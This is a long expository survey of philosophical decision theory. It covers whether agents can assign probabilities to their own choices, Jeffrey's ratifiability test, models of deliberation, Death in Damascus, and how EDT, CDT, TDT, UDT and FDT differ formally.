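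Hájek finds a gap in that argument too. An agent can be certain that she will choose rationally without being certain *what* she will choose, because she may need time to work out which act is best. This is the same logical uncertainty that an agent has when she knows her procedure and inputs but not the output. Someone who saw the answer immediately would have no need to deliberate, so her rationality would crowd out deliberation. Levi's example hides this uncertainty by starting with an agent who already prefers the bus and so has finished most of her deliberation. Hájek adds that a rational agent needn't be certain that she is rational, and that even if she is certain she won't do something, she may still be able to do it.

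### What the probabilities could be used for

Spohn's simplest argument is that an agent chooses the act she likes best, however probable it is, so the act's probability plays no role in her choice. This argument does not depend on bets.

Rabinowicz replies that even if an agent's probabilities for her own choices are useless while she deliberates, that is no reason to think she loses them. Suppose the agent thought yesterday, after years of commuting, that there was an 80% chance she would take the bus today. Starting to deliberate this morning gives her no evidence against that estimate, so it is hard to see why she should lose it. She could even use such estimates to save time, by giving little thought to an unattractive option that she is very unlikely to choose. Spohn responded in private correspondence that this treats decision theory as a theory of how people deliberate, and that such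 a theory is an entirely different subject.

Hájek gives a longer list of uses for probabilities over one's own choices. Probabilities are the standard way to represent uncertainty, and an agent who hasn't decided is uncertain what she will do. Trembling-hand equilibrium assumes that players know how likely they and the others are to slip. In some theories of deliberation, an agent also revises her probabilities for her acts until she reaches a stable choice.

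Hájek points out that banning these probabilities would create gaps elsewhere. If he believes that his twin will choose whatever he chooses, he can't have a probability for the twin's choice either. The same problem arises in Newcomb's problem. The opaque box is full with probability 0.99 if the agent takes one box and 0.01 if she takes both, so

P(one box) = (P(full) − 0.01) / 0.98.

If she thinks the box is full with probability 0.5, she must think that she will take one box with probability 0.5. So if she is not allowed to assign a probability to her act, she is not allowed to assign one to the contents of the box either. This is awkward for CDT, which weights outcomes by the unconditional probabilities of states. It makes no difference in Newcomb's problem, where CDT favours taking both boxes regardless, but it would matter if the better act depended on what was in the box.

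Liu and Price report that James Joyce, a defender of CDT, thinks these probabilities help to explain how deliberation causes an act, though not why the act is rational. Joyce agrees with Spohn and Levi that the probability of an act is no reason to perform it. He calls it fallacious to reason "I am likely to do this, so I should", and would leave an act's probability out of the calculation of any act's expected utility.

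### Evidence about what is up to the agent

In *Deliberation and Prediction*, Vavova (2016) complains that Hájek parodies the best argument for the crowding-out thesis, which concerns agency, instead of reconstructing it. She thinks the argument is easier to appreciate when the choice is harder than picking a wine. In an example she takes from Berislav Marušić, someone is considering running a marathon but has kept only 30% of her past exercise resolutions. In a variant, she is sure to train, but a lottery allocates the places and she has a 30% chance of getting one. A bookmaker who only wants to predict whether she will run should offer the same odds in both cases. But the runner can decide to keep training, while she cannot decide to win the lottery. If she treats her record like the lottery, she is treating something that is up to her as if it weren't, and she may bring about her own failure.

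Vavova does not conclude that the runner has no probability of success. Someone who wants to give up smoking should know how often people fail, so that she can arrange support and pick a quiet month. On this view, deliberation "complicates" prediction by changing what the evidence means for the agent. Vavova leaves open how to represent this change. The runner might be more confident of success than her record suggests, or she might treat her record as weaker evidence than lottery odds. *Self Prediction in Practical Reasoning* (2020) reaches a similar compromise. It partly accepts that an agent who treats her own choices as given fails to acknowledge that they are hers, but denies that this rules out all self-prediction in deliberation.

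These examples show that a prediction can be accurate and useful for planning without being a reason to give up. They do not support the strong thesis as Levi states it, because much of the runner's uncertainty is about later choices, such as whether to train on a wet morning in three months, and Levi allows her to assign probabilities to those.

### How much of the dispute is verbal

In *Heart of DARCness* (2019), Liu and Price argue that the answer depends partly on what counts as a "credence" (a subjective probability) and as an "agent". If credences are whatever Ramsey's bets measure, an agent has none for the act she is choosing. But suppose her phone predicts her choices from her purchases and restaurant bookings. If she and her phone count as one extended agent, that agent does have credences for its acts.

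They also think the gaps that worry Hájek are ordinary. Suppose Miss Marple was 75% confident before lunch that the butler did it, but has since found new evidence and is still thinking it over. A constable who reported that she *is* 75% confident would mislead his superior. She may remember her old estimate, but she is revising it and would not act on it. This explains how a probability could be suspended for a while, but not why deliberation must always suspend one, since a quicker thinker would have a shorter gap.

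Liu and Price take a deeper reason from the philosopher Richard Moran. A person who wants to know whether she believes it is raining normally thinks about the weather, not about her own mind. In the same way, she normally answers "What am I going to do?" by considering what to do. Liu and Price imagine a guest whose landlady asks whether he will have toast, and then whether he expects to order toast today. While he is still deciding, the second question repeats the first.

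They use this idea to argue that Joyce and Levi disagree less than it seems. Joyce treats forming an intention as forming a self-fulfilling belief. As an act comes to look better, the agent grows more confident that she will decide on it, and that confidence is evidence that she will. Ramsey would call this state an intention, not a belief. When Levi says that a deliberating agent cannot predict her act, he means that she cannot predict it from ordinary evidence. Joyce says that such an agent may ignore any earlier evidence about what she is likely to do. So both accept that she does not decide what to do by consulting that evidence.

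This fits Joyce's and Levi's views well but does not resolve the disagreement with Hájek. He thinks an agent's past choices and present inclinations are ordinary evidence about what she will do, and often better evidence than any onlooker has. She doesn't *decide* by consulting this evidence, but it doesn't follow that she can't have a probability based on it.

### The probability of an output and the evidence it carries

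Who is right about this matters little for EDT, because its formula uses the probability of each state given an act and never multiplies by the probability of the act. The table below uses Newcomb's problem to show the difference. The predictor is 99% accurate whichever act the agent performs, and only her probability of taking one box varies.

| P(one box) | P(opaque box is full) | EDT value of one box | EDT value of both boxes | Expected winnings before she chooses |
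|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.108 | $990,000 | $11,000 | $108,900 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | $990,000 | $11,000 | $500,500 |
| 0.9 | 0.892 | $990,000 | $11,000 | $892,100 |

Someone who wanted to buy a share of her winnings before she chose would need the last column, which depends on how likely she is to take one box. She does not need that probability to choose between $990,000 and $11,000, but she does need the link between her output and the prediction, because without it she would take both boxes. Her comparison can therefore omit the probability of her output and still use the output as evidence about the prediction.

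This assumes that the conditional probabilities stay fixed as her confidence changes. If her confidence were evidence about the prediction, these probabilities could change while she deliberated, as they did for the cinema-goer who became more and more sure that there was popcorn.

Levi objects that Newcomb's problem usually gives the probability of an act given the prediction, whereas EDT needs the probability of the prediction given an act. Suppose the predictor is right about 99% of the people it expects to take one box and 99% of those it expects to take both. If the agent thinks there is a 50% chance that it expected her to take one box, then taking one box raises that probability to 99%. If she starts at 1%, taking one box raises it only to 50%. She therefore needs a probability for the prediction, which implies one for her act. Levi concludes that such cases are not proper decision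 problems. The difficulty disappears if she knows instead that the opaque box is full for 99% of the people who take it alone and empty for 99% of those who take both. But if she accepts the 99% figures in both directions, she again acquires a probability for her act, because Rabinowicz's equations then fix it at exactly 50%.

EDT still needs well-defined conditional probabilities. An undecided agent can give each act a probability above zero and use the usual ratio, or she can treat conditional probabilities as basic. Ramsey thought it clearly possible to have a degree of belief in q given p without a definite degree of belief in p. Hájek also prefers this approach. He argues that the probability of an act given that very act should be 1, even if the act has no probability of its own. Rabinowicz would let the agent leave some probabilities unassigned as long as she could fill them in consistently.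 Levi accepts a theory of this kind, but he rejects Jeffrey's original version, which gives every proposition a probability.

Basic conditional probabilities help less if an agent is already certain that she will take both boxes. She can still have a probability for a full box given that she takes only one box, but the ratio rule no longer constrains it. A value of 0.99 would be consistent with her other beliefs, but so would a value of zero, which would lead her to take both boxes. She needs some other reason to choose 0.99, such as the predictor's record with other players.

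## What if the agent takes its own decision as known before acting?

In Newcomb's problem, an agent who has not yet chosen can suppose that she has decided to take one box, revise her beliefs about the prediction to match, and ask whether taking one box still looks best. Richard Jeffrey introduced this test in the second edition of *The Logic of Decision* (1983), after cases like this had convinced him that EDT sometimes favours the wrong act. An act that passes the test is ratifiable, and Jeffrey proposed that an agent should choose only ratifiable acts.

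### The test in Newcomb's problem

Jeffrey described ratifiability only informally. Skyrms (1990), in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, argues that only one formal definition makes sense. Let K range over the states that the agent cannot influence, and let U(B | A) be the value that CDT would give to act B if she first conditioned on A:

U(B | A) = Σ P(K | A) × u(B, K)

Act A fixes her beliefs about the states, and B is the act she evaluates with those beliefs. Act A is ratifiable if, for every alternative B,

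U(A | A) ≥ U(B | A).

With a predictor that is right 99% of the time, Newcomb's problem gives these values:

| | Supposing she has decided on one box | Supposing she has decided on both |
|---|---|---|
| Value of taking one box | $990,000 | $10,000 |
| Value of taking both boxes | $991,000 | $11,000 |

In each column, taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more. Taking both is therefore ratifiable and taking one is not.

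The EDT values of the two acts, $990,000 and $11,000, lie on the table's diagonal, because U(A | A) is the EDT value of A. EDT compares these two figures. The ratifiability test compares figures only within a column, where the chance of a full box is the same for both acts. This is a CDT comparison using beliefs conditioned on the supposed decision.

The definition also relies on a causal judgement about which facts count as states outside the agent's influence. Skyrms points out that anyone who can make that judgement could apply CDT directly. He therefore doubts that ratifiability matters much as a repair to EDT, and values it more for the questions it raises about deliberation and self-knowledge.

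### How the test removes the evidence

If the agent supposes that she has decided on one box, she is conditioning on the output of her procedure, which is the common parent of her act and the prediction. The output then screens off the act from the prediction, so her physical act gives her no further evidence about the opaque box, and even EDT would favour taking both boxes. Demski has described ratifiability in much the same way, as conditioning on the hidden parent that made EDT and CDT differ. Conditioning on the output is a very strong form of the tickle defence, in which the agent knows her output as well as her desires.

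The $991,000 in the table is what she would expect if she decided on one box and then took both. Her procedure cannot return "one box" and also have her take both on purpose, so she could get this only through a slip or a change of mind that the predictor missed. Two-boxers will say that the figure still shows what the extra box is worth to her. But if she is choosing an output, her options are the two figures on the diagonal, which the test never compares. The test shows that the evidence disappears once she knows her decision, which leaves open whether she should use the evidence to reach that decision.

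Skyrms also proves that a little self-knowledge can remove the conflict between the theories. Suppose the agent knows that she will think or gather information, update on what she learns, and then choose the act with the highest causal expected value. She also knows which act she would choose for every possible finding, including how she would break ties. She must then already be certain that she will choose an act that is ratifiable now. Learning that she will choose a particular act tells her only that one of the findings that would lead her to it will occur. The act is best given each of those findings, so it is also best given that one of them will occur, which makes it ratifiable.

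In Newcomb's problem, such an agent is certain from the start that she will take both boxes. One-boxing therefore has probability zero, so its EDT value is undefined and EDT gives no advice that conflicts with CDT's. But the proof assumes that the agent maximises *causal* expected value, so it gives a follower of EDT no reason to expect that she will take both boxes.

### When ratifiability gives poor guidance

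Several acts can be ratifiable at once. In Skyrms's "Nice Demon" case, a demon predicts which of two acts the agent will choose and arranges the rewards accordingly. If the prediction is right, she gets 1 for the first act or 2 for the second. If it is wrong, she gets nothing. She is certain that the demon is right, so each act is best on the supposition that she has decided on it. EDT assigns the acts values of 1 and 2, whichever act she expects to choose. But if she becomes certain that she will choose the first, CDT assigns them values of 1 and 0, so it favors the act with the smaller reward.

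Skyrms uses this case to show that no coherent model of gradual deliberation can make the two theories' values agree at the end from every starting point. To do so, the model would have to make the agent start doubting the demon. A bettor could get from her, for free, a bet that pays if the demon is wrong, and sell it back to her at a profit once she has doubts. Skyrms grants that defenders of Jeffrey's approach could reply that a rational agent should not start out with such beliefs.

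Demski found a problem with choosing whichever ratifiable act has the highest expected value, a rule that works in the Nice Demon case. The problem arises for the robots that cannot observe whether they love smoking. Suppose smoke-lovers also hate being smoke-lovers, and value it at −1,000. A pattern of behaviour that leaves them unsure whether they love smoking then has a much higher expected value than one that reveals it, although they are smoke-lovers either way. The rule would have them avoid smoking to avoid bad news, the kind of reasoning that ratifiability was supposed to prevent.

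The only ratifiable act can also be a bad one. Schwarz reports a case from Skyrms in which an agent may open one of two boxes, which is sure to get her at least a dollar, or open neither and get one cent. If the predictor foresaw that she would open neither, it left both boxes empty. So if she supposes that she has decided to open neither, she should expect the boxes to be empty, and the cent looks best. Opening neither is the only ratifiable act, yet opening a box would get her at least a hundred times as much.

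### Beliefs that change during deliberation

Skyrms also modelled deliberation as a gradual process, and Huttegger describes this model and then modifies it. The agent starts with some probability that she will take both boxes. This probability rises while taking both has the higher expected value and falls while taking one box does. In the model, her current estimates are her best guess at her final ones, so she grows more confident that she will choose whichever act currently has the higher expected value. That confidence may change her beliefs about the prediction, which changes the expected values and leads her to adjust her probability again.

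An agent who follows EDT chooses based on the gap between the probability of a full box given one-boxing and its probability given two-boxing. A general formula from Khan implies that, with the usual prizes, EDT favours one box exactly when this gap exceeds 0.001, the ratio of $1,000 to $1,000,000. If the conditional probabilities stay at 0.99 and 0.01, the gap stays at 0.98 and she takes one box. Eells and Jeffrey thought that the gap would disappear as she came to know her own mind.

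Skyrms expressed their idea by assuming that the gap shrinks smoothly to zero as she becomes certain of either act. For example, let x be her probability of taking both boxes, and let the gap be 3.92 × x × (1 − x). The gap is 0.98 when x is 0.5, and falls to 0.001 when x is about 0.00026 or 0.99974. If x starts between these two values, EDT favours one box and x falls. Once x drops below 0.00026, EDT favours both boxes and x rises again. x therefore settles near 0.00026, which leaves her about 99.97% sure that she will take one box but, in Skyrms's words, "never free of those nagging Eellsian doubts". She becomes certain of taking both only if x starts above 0.99974.

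Eells replied that an agent under pressure to decide would not stay in this state. Huttegger objects that EDT does not take into account whether someone rushes or delays, so Eells had proposed a different theory. Huttegger instead changes Skyrms's other assumption. In his model, the two conditional probabilities move towards each other as deliberation continues, however sure or unsure the agent is of her choice, and once they meet they stay equal.

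An agent in this model may lean towards taking one box at first. But the gap keeps closing, and once it falls below 0.001, EDT favours taking both boxes and she starts to move towards that choice. Huttegger shows that she ends up certain of taking both, except from some special starting points on the boundary of the model. The precise speeds of the two processes don't affect this result. The point where Skyrms's agent gets stuck is now unstable, because any further narrowing of the gap favours taking both boxes.

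The argument works only if the agent's beliefs change smoothly, in the directions described, and nothing else affects them. Deliberation must also uncover nearly all the evidence that her act would provide. With the usual prizes, all but about a thousandth of the original gap must disappear. Huttegger accepts that this may not happen if the agent thinks the predictor knows more about how she decides than she does. He says an agent acts with *integrity* if her choice rests only on her beliefs, her utilities and a decision rule she accepts. In his view, EDT and CDT still conflict only when she expects to act without integrity.

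This conclusion is doubtful when the predictor runs a copy of the agent's code. Even if her choice depends only on her beliefs, utilities and decision rule, her act is still excellent evidence of the copy's output as long as she is unsure of her own. Skyrms's assumption ties the gap to her uncertainty about her choice, so it fits this predictor better than Huttegger's, which lets the gap close while she is undecided.

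### Jeffrey's later view

Jeffrey later moved away from the idea that the gap should close. His chapter *Decision* proposes a test for whether someone regards one thing as promoting another. She must think the second more likely given the first than without it, and both conditional probabilities must stay constant as her probability for the first changes. An agent facing a real decision expects changes in her probabilities for her acts to change her other probabilities in this way.

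Jeffrey's example is a smoker who believes, as the statistician R. A. Fisher suggested, that a gene may cause both smoking and lung cancer. People with the bad version of the gene continue smoking with probability 0.9 and get cancer with probability 0.2. For everyone else, the figures are 0.5 and 0.01. If her probability of having the bad version is 0.3, her probability of cancer is 0.093 if she continues and 0.025 if she quits. With Jeffrey's utilities, quitting looks better by 1.8. But if she becomes certain whether she has the bad version, continuing looks better, by 4.2 if she has it and by 4.96 if she doesn't.

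Here, information about her genes changes the conditional probabilities of cancer given her act. Jeffrey concludes that she is finding out how her mind is already made up, rather than really making a decision. He also considers Newcomb's problem badly posed because its usual description fixes how likely the agent is to choose each act, a reason close to Levi's.

That objection does not apply if the description gives only the probability of each prediction given each *output*. If a predictor runs an agent's code, she can become more or less confident that her procedure returns "one box" without changing her probability of a full box given that output. By Jeffrey's test, she regards the output as promoting a full box, though it does not physically cause one.

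### Death in Damascus

Some problems have no ratifiable act. The best known is Gibbard and Harper's "Death in Damascus". *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Soares and Levinstein 2017) gives a version in which Death tells a woman in Damascus that he is coming for her tomorrow. She can stay, or pay $1 to flee to Aleppo. Death has already predicted which city she will be in and chosen to go there, and his predictions are never wrong. She dies if they are in the same city, and she values her life at $1,000.

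| | Supposing she has decided to stay | Supposing she has decided to flee |
|---|---|---|
| Value of staying | $0 | $1,000 |
| Value of fleeing | $999 | −$1 |

Whichever act she supposes she has decided on, the other looks better. Under EDT, she compares the two figures on the diagonal, $0 for staying and −$1 for the other act, so she should stay.

This can happen without any predictor. Soares and Levinstein also discuss Joyce's "Murder Lesion" case, in which an agent decides whether to shoot a tyrant. A fifth of the population has a lesion that makes people more willing to shoot but makes them miss. Eight in ten people with the lesion shoot, compared with one in ten people without it, who always hit. A miss is worth −30, a hit 10, and not shooting 0. Neither act is ratifiable, because supposing that she will do either one makes the other better. If she supposes that she will shoot, her probability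 of having the lesion is 2/3, so shooting is worth about −16.7. If she supposes that she won't, the probability is about 0.05, so shooting would be worth about 7.9.

Joyce's version of CDT has the agent keep revising her beliefs until they settle. Suppose the woman in Damascus starts out 90% sure that she will stay. Staying is then worth 0.1 × $1,000 = $100, and fleeing is worth 0.9 × $1,000 − $1 = $899. She knows that she prefers acts with higher expected value, so she becomes more confident that she will flee, and therefore that Death will be in Aleppo. She recalculates and continues until the two acts are equally good. If s is her probability of staying, this happens when

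1,000 × (1 − s) = 1,000 × s − 1,

so s = 0.5005, and her probability of fleeing is 0.4995.

Strictly, this equilibrium determines what the agent should believe, not what she should do. According to Soares and Levinstein, Joyce thinks the agent may then choose either act or toss a coin with any bias. Frank Arntzenius, who has a similar theory, thinks CDT may offer no guidance on the act itself. Plommer (2015), in *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions*, argues that a related proposal, in which deliberation ends in a "mixed" decision, often miscalculates expected value, and tentatively prefers Joyce's proposal.

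Soares and Levinstein assume that the agent chooses by tossing a coin weighted to the equilibrium probabilities, because otherwise her beliefs about her own behaviour would be inaccurate over many such cases. She then pays to flee in nearly half of the cases and dies in all of them. At equilibrium, CDT assigns each act an expected value of $499.50, although she knows that both lead to her death.

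An agent might hope to escape by randomising. Skyrms notes that a free and unpredictable random choice would provide a ratifiable option in problems like this, but randomising might be expensive, or the predictor might foresee its result. Ahmed devised a case in which fleeing is free and the agent can pay $1 for a coin that Death cannot predict. The coin would raise her chance of survival from zero to one half. Under CDT, however, buying the coin is worth $499, and at least one of the two free options is always worth $500 or more, so she declines it. Soares and Levinstein find it hard to believe that even committed defenders of CDT would decline it.

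Ratifiability can also exclude the best available act. In another case from Soares and Levinstein, the agent may stay, flee for free, or climb Mount Olympus at a cost of $1,001. Staying or fleeing is worth $1,000 if she avoids Death and nothing if she meets him. If she climbs and Death meets her on the mountain, she gets to talk with the gods and nets $500. If Death is elsewhere, she survives and nets −$1.

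If Death is on the mountain, staying and fleeing are each worth $1,000 and climbing only $500. If he is in one of the cities, even going to that city is worth $0, while climbing is worth −$1. Climbing is the worst act wherever Death is, so it is not ratifiable under any version of the test. But an agent who climbs gets $500, while one who stays or flees meets Death and gets nothing, so EDT recommends climbing.

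### Khan's result

Khan applied Huttegger's model to Death in Damascus, where survival is worth 10 and fleeing subtracts 1. Let a be the probability that Death is in Aleppo given that the agent stays, and b the probability that he is there given that she flees. Staying has an expected value of 10a and fleeing 9 − 10b, so EDT favours staying if a + b is above 0.9, favours fleeing if it is below 0.9, and is indifferent if it equals 0.9.

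In Huttegger's model, a and b approach each other, but the model doesn't specify how. Khan thinks it most plausible that they move by equal amounts and meet at their average, since the agent has no reason to trust one more than the other. Their sum then never changes. She ends up certain of staying if the sum starts above 0.9, and certain of fleeing if it starts below. If it starts at exactly 0.9, her probability of fleeing does not change. In Newcomb's problem, EDT's preference depends on the *difference* between the two conditional probabilities. Deliberation shrinks this difference, so every starting point leads to two-boxing.

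The model therefore gives no single answer to Death in Damascus, though it does give one if Death is equally reliable in both cities. If he is right 99% of the time in each, a is 0.01 and b is 0.99. These add up to 1, as they would for any other shared level of reliability, so she stays. EDT recommends the same without any deliberation. On Joyce's approach, her probability of fleeing would end up at about 0.449. (Khan gives 0.474, which doesn't fit these payoffs.) To reach 0.449 in Huttegger's model, she would have to start with exactly the right beliefs, or a and b would have to move unequally and at exactly the right speed. Khan concludes that the attempt to reconcile EDT with CDT has so far failed for unstable problems.

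### An agent that knows its policy

Demski considered an EDT agent that deliberately acts at random on a small fraction of occasions and otherwise follows a policy it knows in advance. The randomness gives every act a probability above zero, so EDT can evaluate them all. But the agent's knowledge of its policy removes most of the correlations that distinguish EDT from CDT.

In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Suppose the agent plays against a copy of itself and knows that each cooperates except on a random 1% of occasions. If their random draws are independent, the agent's defection is evidence only about its own draw. The copy still cooperates with probability 0.99, so EDT favours defecting. By the same reasoning, the agent takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem if the predictor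 foresees its policy but not its random draws.

The correlations remain if something else predicts the random part of the agent's decision too. A perfect predictor will have left the opaque box empty if the agent takes both boxes, even by chance, so EDT recommends taking one box and CDT recommends taking both. Likewise, if Death foresees every random draw, CDT still has the agent flee about half the time, as if randomising could help, and EDT does not. So for an agent with this self-knowledge, the two theories agree when its random draws carry no information about anything it cares about except the effects of its acts.

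Demski proposed removing the remaining disagreement by changing the causal graph that CDT uses. Under the proposed "Law of Logical Causality", the agent must treat an event as an effect of its act if learning about the event would change the probability it gives to the act. Death's location and a perfect predictor's prediction would then count as effects, and CDT would agree with EDT. A lesion that influences only which policy the agent adopts would not count as an effect, because the agent already knows its policy. But a lesion that made the agent's hand slip after it had decided might count as an effect of the slip, which seems to reverse the causal order. Demski described the law as rough and said the whole argument badly needed to be formalised.

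A commenter tested the law on a problem called Troll Bridge, in which a troll destroys a bridge if the agent crosses it and Peano arithmetic is inconsistent. In a version with probabilities, the agent's chance of crossing depends on whether arithmetic is consistent. The law then requires the agent to treat the consistency of arithmetic as an effect of its act, so if crossing is a sign of inconsistency, the agent will conclude that crossing would make arithmetic inconsistent and will refuse to use a safe bridge. Demski agreed that the law seems to go wrong here for this reason, but suspected that Troll Bridge is outside the cases where ratifiability could justify the law.

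## How does choosing an output differ formally from choosing an act?

The ratifiability test compares acts under a single supposed decision, whereas TDT, UDT and FDT have the agent compare the supposed decisions with each other. In Newcomb's problem, the agent compares a world in which its procedure returns "one box" with one in which it returns "both boxes". EDT arrives at the same expected values, $990,000 and $11,000, so it is easy to miss that EDT supposes acts rather than outputs of the procedure.

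### The formulas

Yudkowsky and Soares begin with a formula that EDT, CDT and FDT share:

value of a = Σ P(o if a) × u(o)

Here a is one of the agent's options, o ranges over the possible outcomes, and u(o) is an outcome's utility. P(o if a) is the probability of o in the scenario that the agent imagines when it considers a. The theories disagree only about how to build that scenario. Each has the agent choose the a with the highest expected utility, calculated as follows:

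EDT: E(V | OBS = x, ACT = a)

CDT: E(V | OBS = x, do(ACT = a))

FDT: E(V | do(F(x) = a))

E is the expected value, and V is the utility of the outcome. OBS is what the agent observes, x is what it has actually observed, and ACT is its physical act. F(x) is a variable in the agent's model of the world that represents the FDT procedure's output on input x. The variable's full name also lists the agent's probabilities and graph, because the output might depend on them.

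This makes the model refer to itself, since the graph contains a variable whose name mentions the graph. Yudkowsky and Soares consider this harmless. The agent needs a variable for its output but does not need to know the variable's value. A theorem Stephen Kleene published in 1938 also shows how to build a data structure containing an accurate description of itself.

In the FDT graph for Newcomb's problem, arrows run from F(x) to the act and to the prediction. Setting F(x) to "one box" therefore changes both, and the opaque box is full with probability 0.99. CDT intervenes on the act alone, so the prediction stays as it was. EDT, CDT and FDT agree whenever everything that correlates with the act, apart from F(x), is an effect of the act.

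In the FDT formula, Yudkowsky and Soares assume that the agent already has a graph of what depends on its output, just as CDT assumes that the agent has a causal graph. They would have preferred an operation that works out how the world would look if any chosen mathematical statement were true, but they did not know how to define one.

An FDT agent that is nearly certain it will take one box doesn't switch to taking both, even though it is also about 99% sure that the opaque box is full. To consider taking both boxes, it has to imagine its procedure returning "both boxes", and in that scenario the opaque box is probably empty. It therefore never calculates the $991,000 that the ratifiability test gives for taking both boxes after deciding on one.

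TDT came first, and its formula in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* is similar. The agent chooses the a that maximises

Σ u(o) × P(this computation returns a □→ o | rest of universe).

The arrow □→ represents the counterfactual "if this computation returned a, then o would happen." The agent evaluates it by setting the node for the computation's result to a and recalculating the nodes downstream. "This computation" is the calculation of the formula, which refers to itself by a technique that Kurt Gödel used in arithmetic. "Rest of universe" covers what the agent knows about everything else, including the initial state of its own computation.

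The 2009 formula clearly uses an intervention. The later *Timeless Decision Theory* describes the procedure as finding the best expected utility "conditional upon" the output, which could suggest conditioning instead. Yudkowsky put off giving a formal algorithm in that work so that he could add further steps related to ratifiability.

FDT and TDT also treat observations differently. If an FDT agent observes y instead of x, it intervenes on F(y) instead of F(x) and does not condition on y.

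### Dai's "evidential" version

Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009) describes the theory later known as UDT. In it, an agent with source code S receives an input X, containing all its memories and sensory data, and must return an output Y. If S returns Y on X, any program that calls S with the input X receives Y, and the agent can trace what that program does next. A program that calls a different but logically equivalent subroutine also receives Y. So does the physical universe, if one thinks of it as a very large program that runs S somewhere inside it.

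The agent then returns the Y that maximises

Σ P_Y(E) × U(E).

E is a list of histories, one for each world-program that the agent cares about, describing everything that happens when the program runs. U(E) is the utility of that list. P_Y(E) is the probability the agent gives to E when it considers returning Y. A "mathematical intuition subroutine" supplies these probabilities, and Dai left open how it works. The formula therefore specifies that the agent varies its output, but not whether it conditions on that output or intervenes on it.

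Yudkowsky wrote *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* after Dai asked why he hadn't mentioned earlier that his theory was mainly about logical uncertainty. In the discussion that followed, Dai observed that Yudkowsky had specified a "causal" timeless theory, while Dai's own could be called "evidential". Dai explained the evidential version with a rule for evaluating a strategy T, which maps inputs to outputs:

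1. Take "S is logically equivalent to T" as a provisional axiom.
2. Recompute all logical uncertainties with that axiom in place.
3. Calculate the expected utility that results.

The agent repeats this for each strategy and follows the best one. It needs no causal graph, because whatever it can infer from the axiom counts as a consequence of the strategy. If a predictor runs S, the agent can immediately infer from the axiom what the predictor will find.

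Dai thought this was simpler and asked what advantage the causal version had. The first answer was screening off, which stops a TDT agent from inferring anything about what led to the output it supposes. Without screening off, an agent that crosses the road only when no car is coming could suppose that it crosses now and infer that no car is coming.

Another reply suggested that the two versions might be the same. TDT already screens off all the information that goes into the decision, so if an agent also declined to update on its observations, as Dai proposed, the causal machinery might be redundant. The writer was not sure that this would work. For an agent that knows every parent of its act, conditioning on the act is equivalent to intervening on it. Applying this result to the output instead of the act gives the idea some support, but the result requires that any uncertainty the agent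 still has about its output be unrelated to anything upstream.

Dai's rule also has a drawback. When the strategies differ, at most one of the provisional axioms is true, and an agent that can refute a false one can derive anything from it, as in the five-and-ten problem. The rule works only as long as the agent has not worked out too much about itself. Yudkowsky and Soares face a version of the same problem when they draw the graph.

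The theories can be arranged by what the agent varies and how it does so:

| What the agent varies | By conditioning | By intervening |
|---|---|---|
| Its act | EDT | CDT |
| Its output on the actual input | The version of FDT that Yudkowsky and Soares set aside | TDT and FDT |
| Its policy | Dai's axiom rule | The form of FDT that Yudkowsky and Soares prefer |

Yudkowsky and Soares write their formula for single outputs because choosing a policy instead would make no difference in the problems they discuss. It does matter in some problems with several agents. Suppose two copies of an agent receive the inputs "1" and "2", and win a prize only if they pick different boxes. An agent that chooses a policy can settle on "left on 1, right on 2" and be sure of winning, while an agent that chooses only its output on "1" has to guess what its procedure returns on "2".

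It is less clear where UDT itself belongs. Yudkowsky's *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory* interprets it causally, with a fixed weighting over all possible universes, a causal graph for each, and an intervention on the agent's output in all of them at once. But Dai had meant UDT to be much closer to EDT. According to the LessWrong wiki's entry on Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory, the FDT paper began as an attempt to describe what TDT and UDT had in common, and Dai was invited to co-author it. The paper came to rely heavily on ideas from CDT, however, and presented FDT as a move from physical to logical causation, so Dai declined.

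MacDermott and colleagues nevertheless prefer to group UDT with FDT. They note that neither theory has a full formal definition, which makes them hard to compare, but that both seem meant to capture the same kind of dependence.

### A prisoner's dilemma between copies

A prisoner's dilemma between two copies of one agent has no predictor, unlike Newcomb's problem, where the predictor can seem like a device for rewarding odd behaviour. Each copy cares only about its own payoff, and they cannot communicate. The first number in each cell is the agent's payoff and the second is its copy's.

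| | Copy cooperates | Copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 5, 5 | 0, 6 |
| Agent defects | 6, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose the copies are exact and deterministic and have the same inputs. An EDT agent conditions on its act, which its copy's act always matches, so cooperating is worth 5 and defecting is worth 1. An FDT agent sets the output of the procedure that both copies run, and gets the same values. A UDT agent treats the world as a program that calls S twice with the same input, so returning "cooperate" leads to 5 and returning "defect" leads to 1. All three theories recommend cooperating.

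CDT recommends defecting. Let q be the agent's probability that its copy cooperates. Since the agent's act doesn't affect the copy, the same q applies to both options. Cooperating is worth 5q, and defecting is worth 6q + (1 − q) = 5q + 1. Defecting is better by 1 for any q, just as taking both boxes was better by $1,000.

If the copies are imperfect, suppose their choices match with probability r, whichever choice the agent makes. Given that the agent cooperates, it expects 5r. Given that it defects, it expects r + 6(1 − r) = 6 − 5r. Conditioning therefore favours cooperation when

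5r > 6 − 5r,

which means when r is above 0.6.

FDT gives the same threshold if mismatches are faults in carrying out a shared output, such as when a cosmic ray flips one copy's choice. But FDT's recommendation also depends on why the choices match. Suppose the other player runs the same procedure with probability s, and otherwise cooperates or defects for unrelated reasons. Cooperating gains 4 if the procedure is shared and loses 1 if it is not, so FDT favours cooperation when 4s > 1 − s, or s > 0.2. If the unrelated player is equally likely to cooperate or defect, s = 0.2 corresponds to r = 0.6, and the two thresholds agree. But if the choices match only because both players grew up with the same habits, and nothing about the other player depends on the agent's output, FDT recommends defecting however high r is.

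The case of exact copies provides one of the most direct arguments against CDT. Suppose the agent starts out 99% sure that its copy will defect. CDT then assigns cooperating an expected value of 5 × 0.01 = 0.05. But if the agent did cooperate, it would get 5, because a copy running the same deterministic code on the same inputs would cooperate too, barring a malfunction. An agent that uses the 0.05 figure is therefore comparing its options by a payoff it shouldn't expect to receive.

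Yudkowsky points out that a TDT agent that tries the other option once, out of curiosity, gets the result it predicted for that option, while a CDT agent that tries taking one box has to change its prediction first. A causal decision theorist would reply that a proper test of what an act contributes needs an outside force that the predictor did not foresee to press the button. With the copies, that would mean forcing one to cooperate while leaving the other alone, and the copy that cooperated would do worse.

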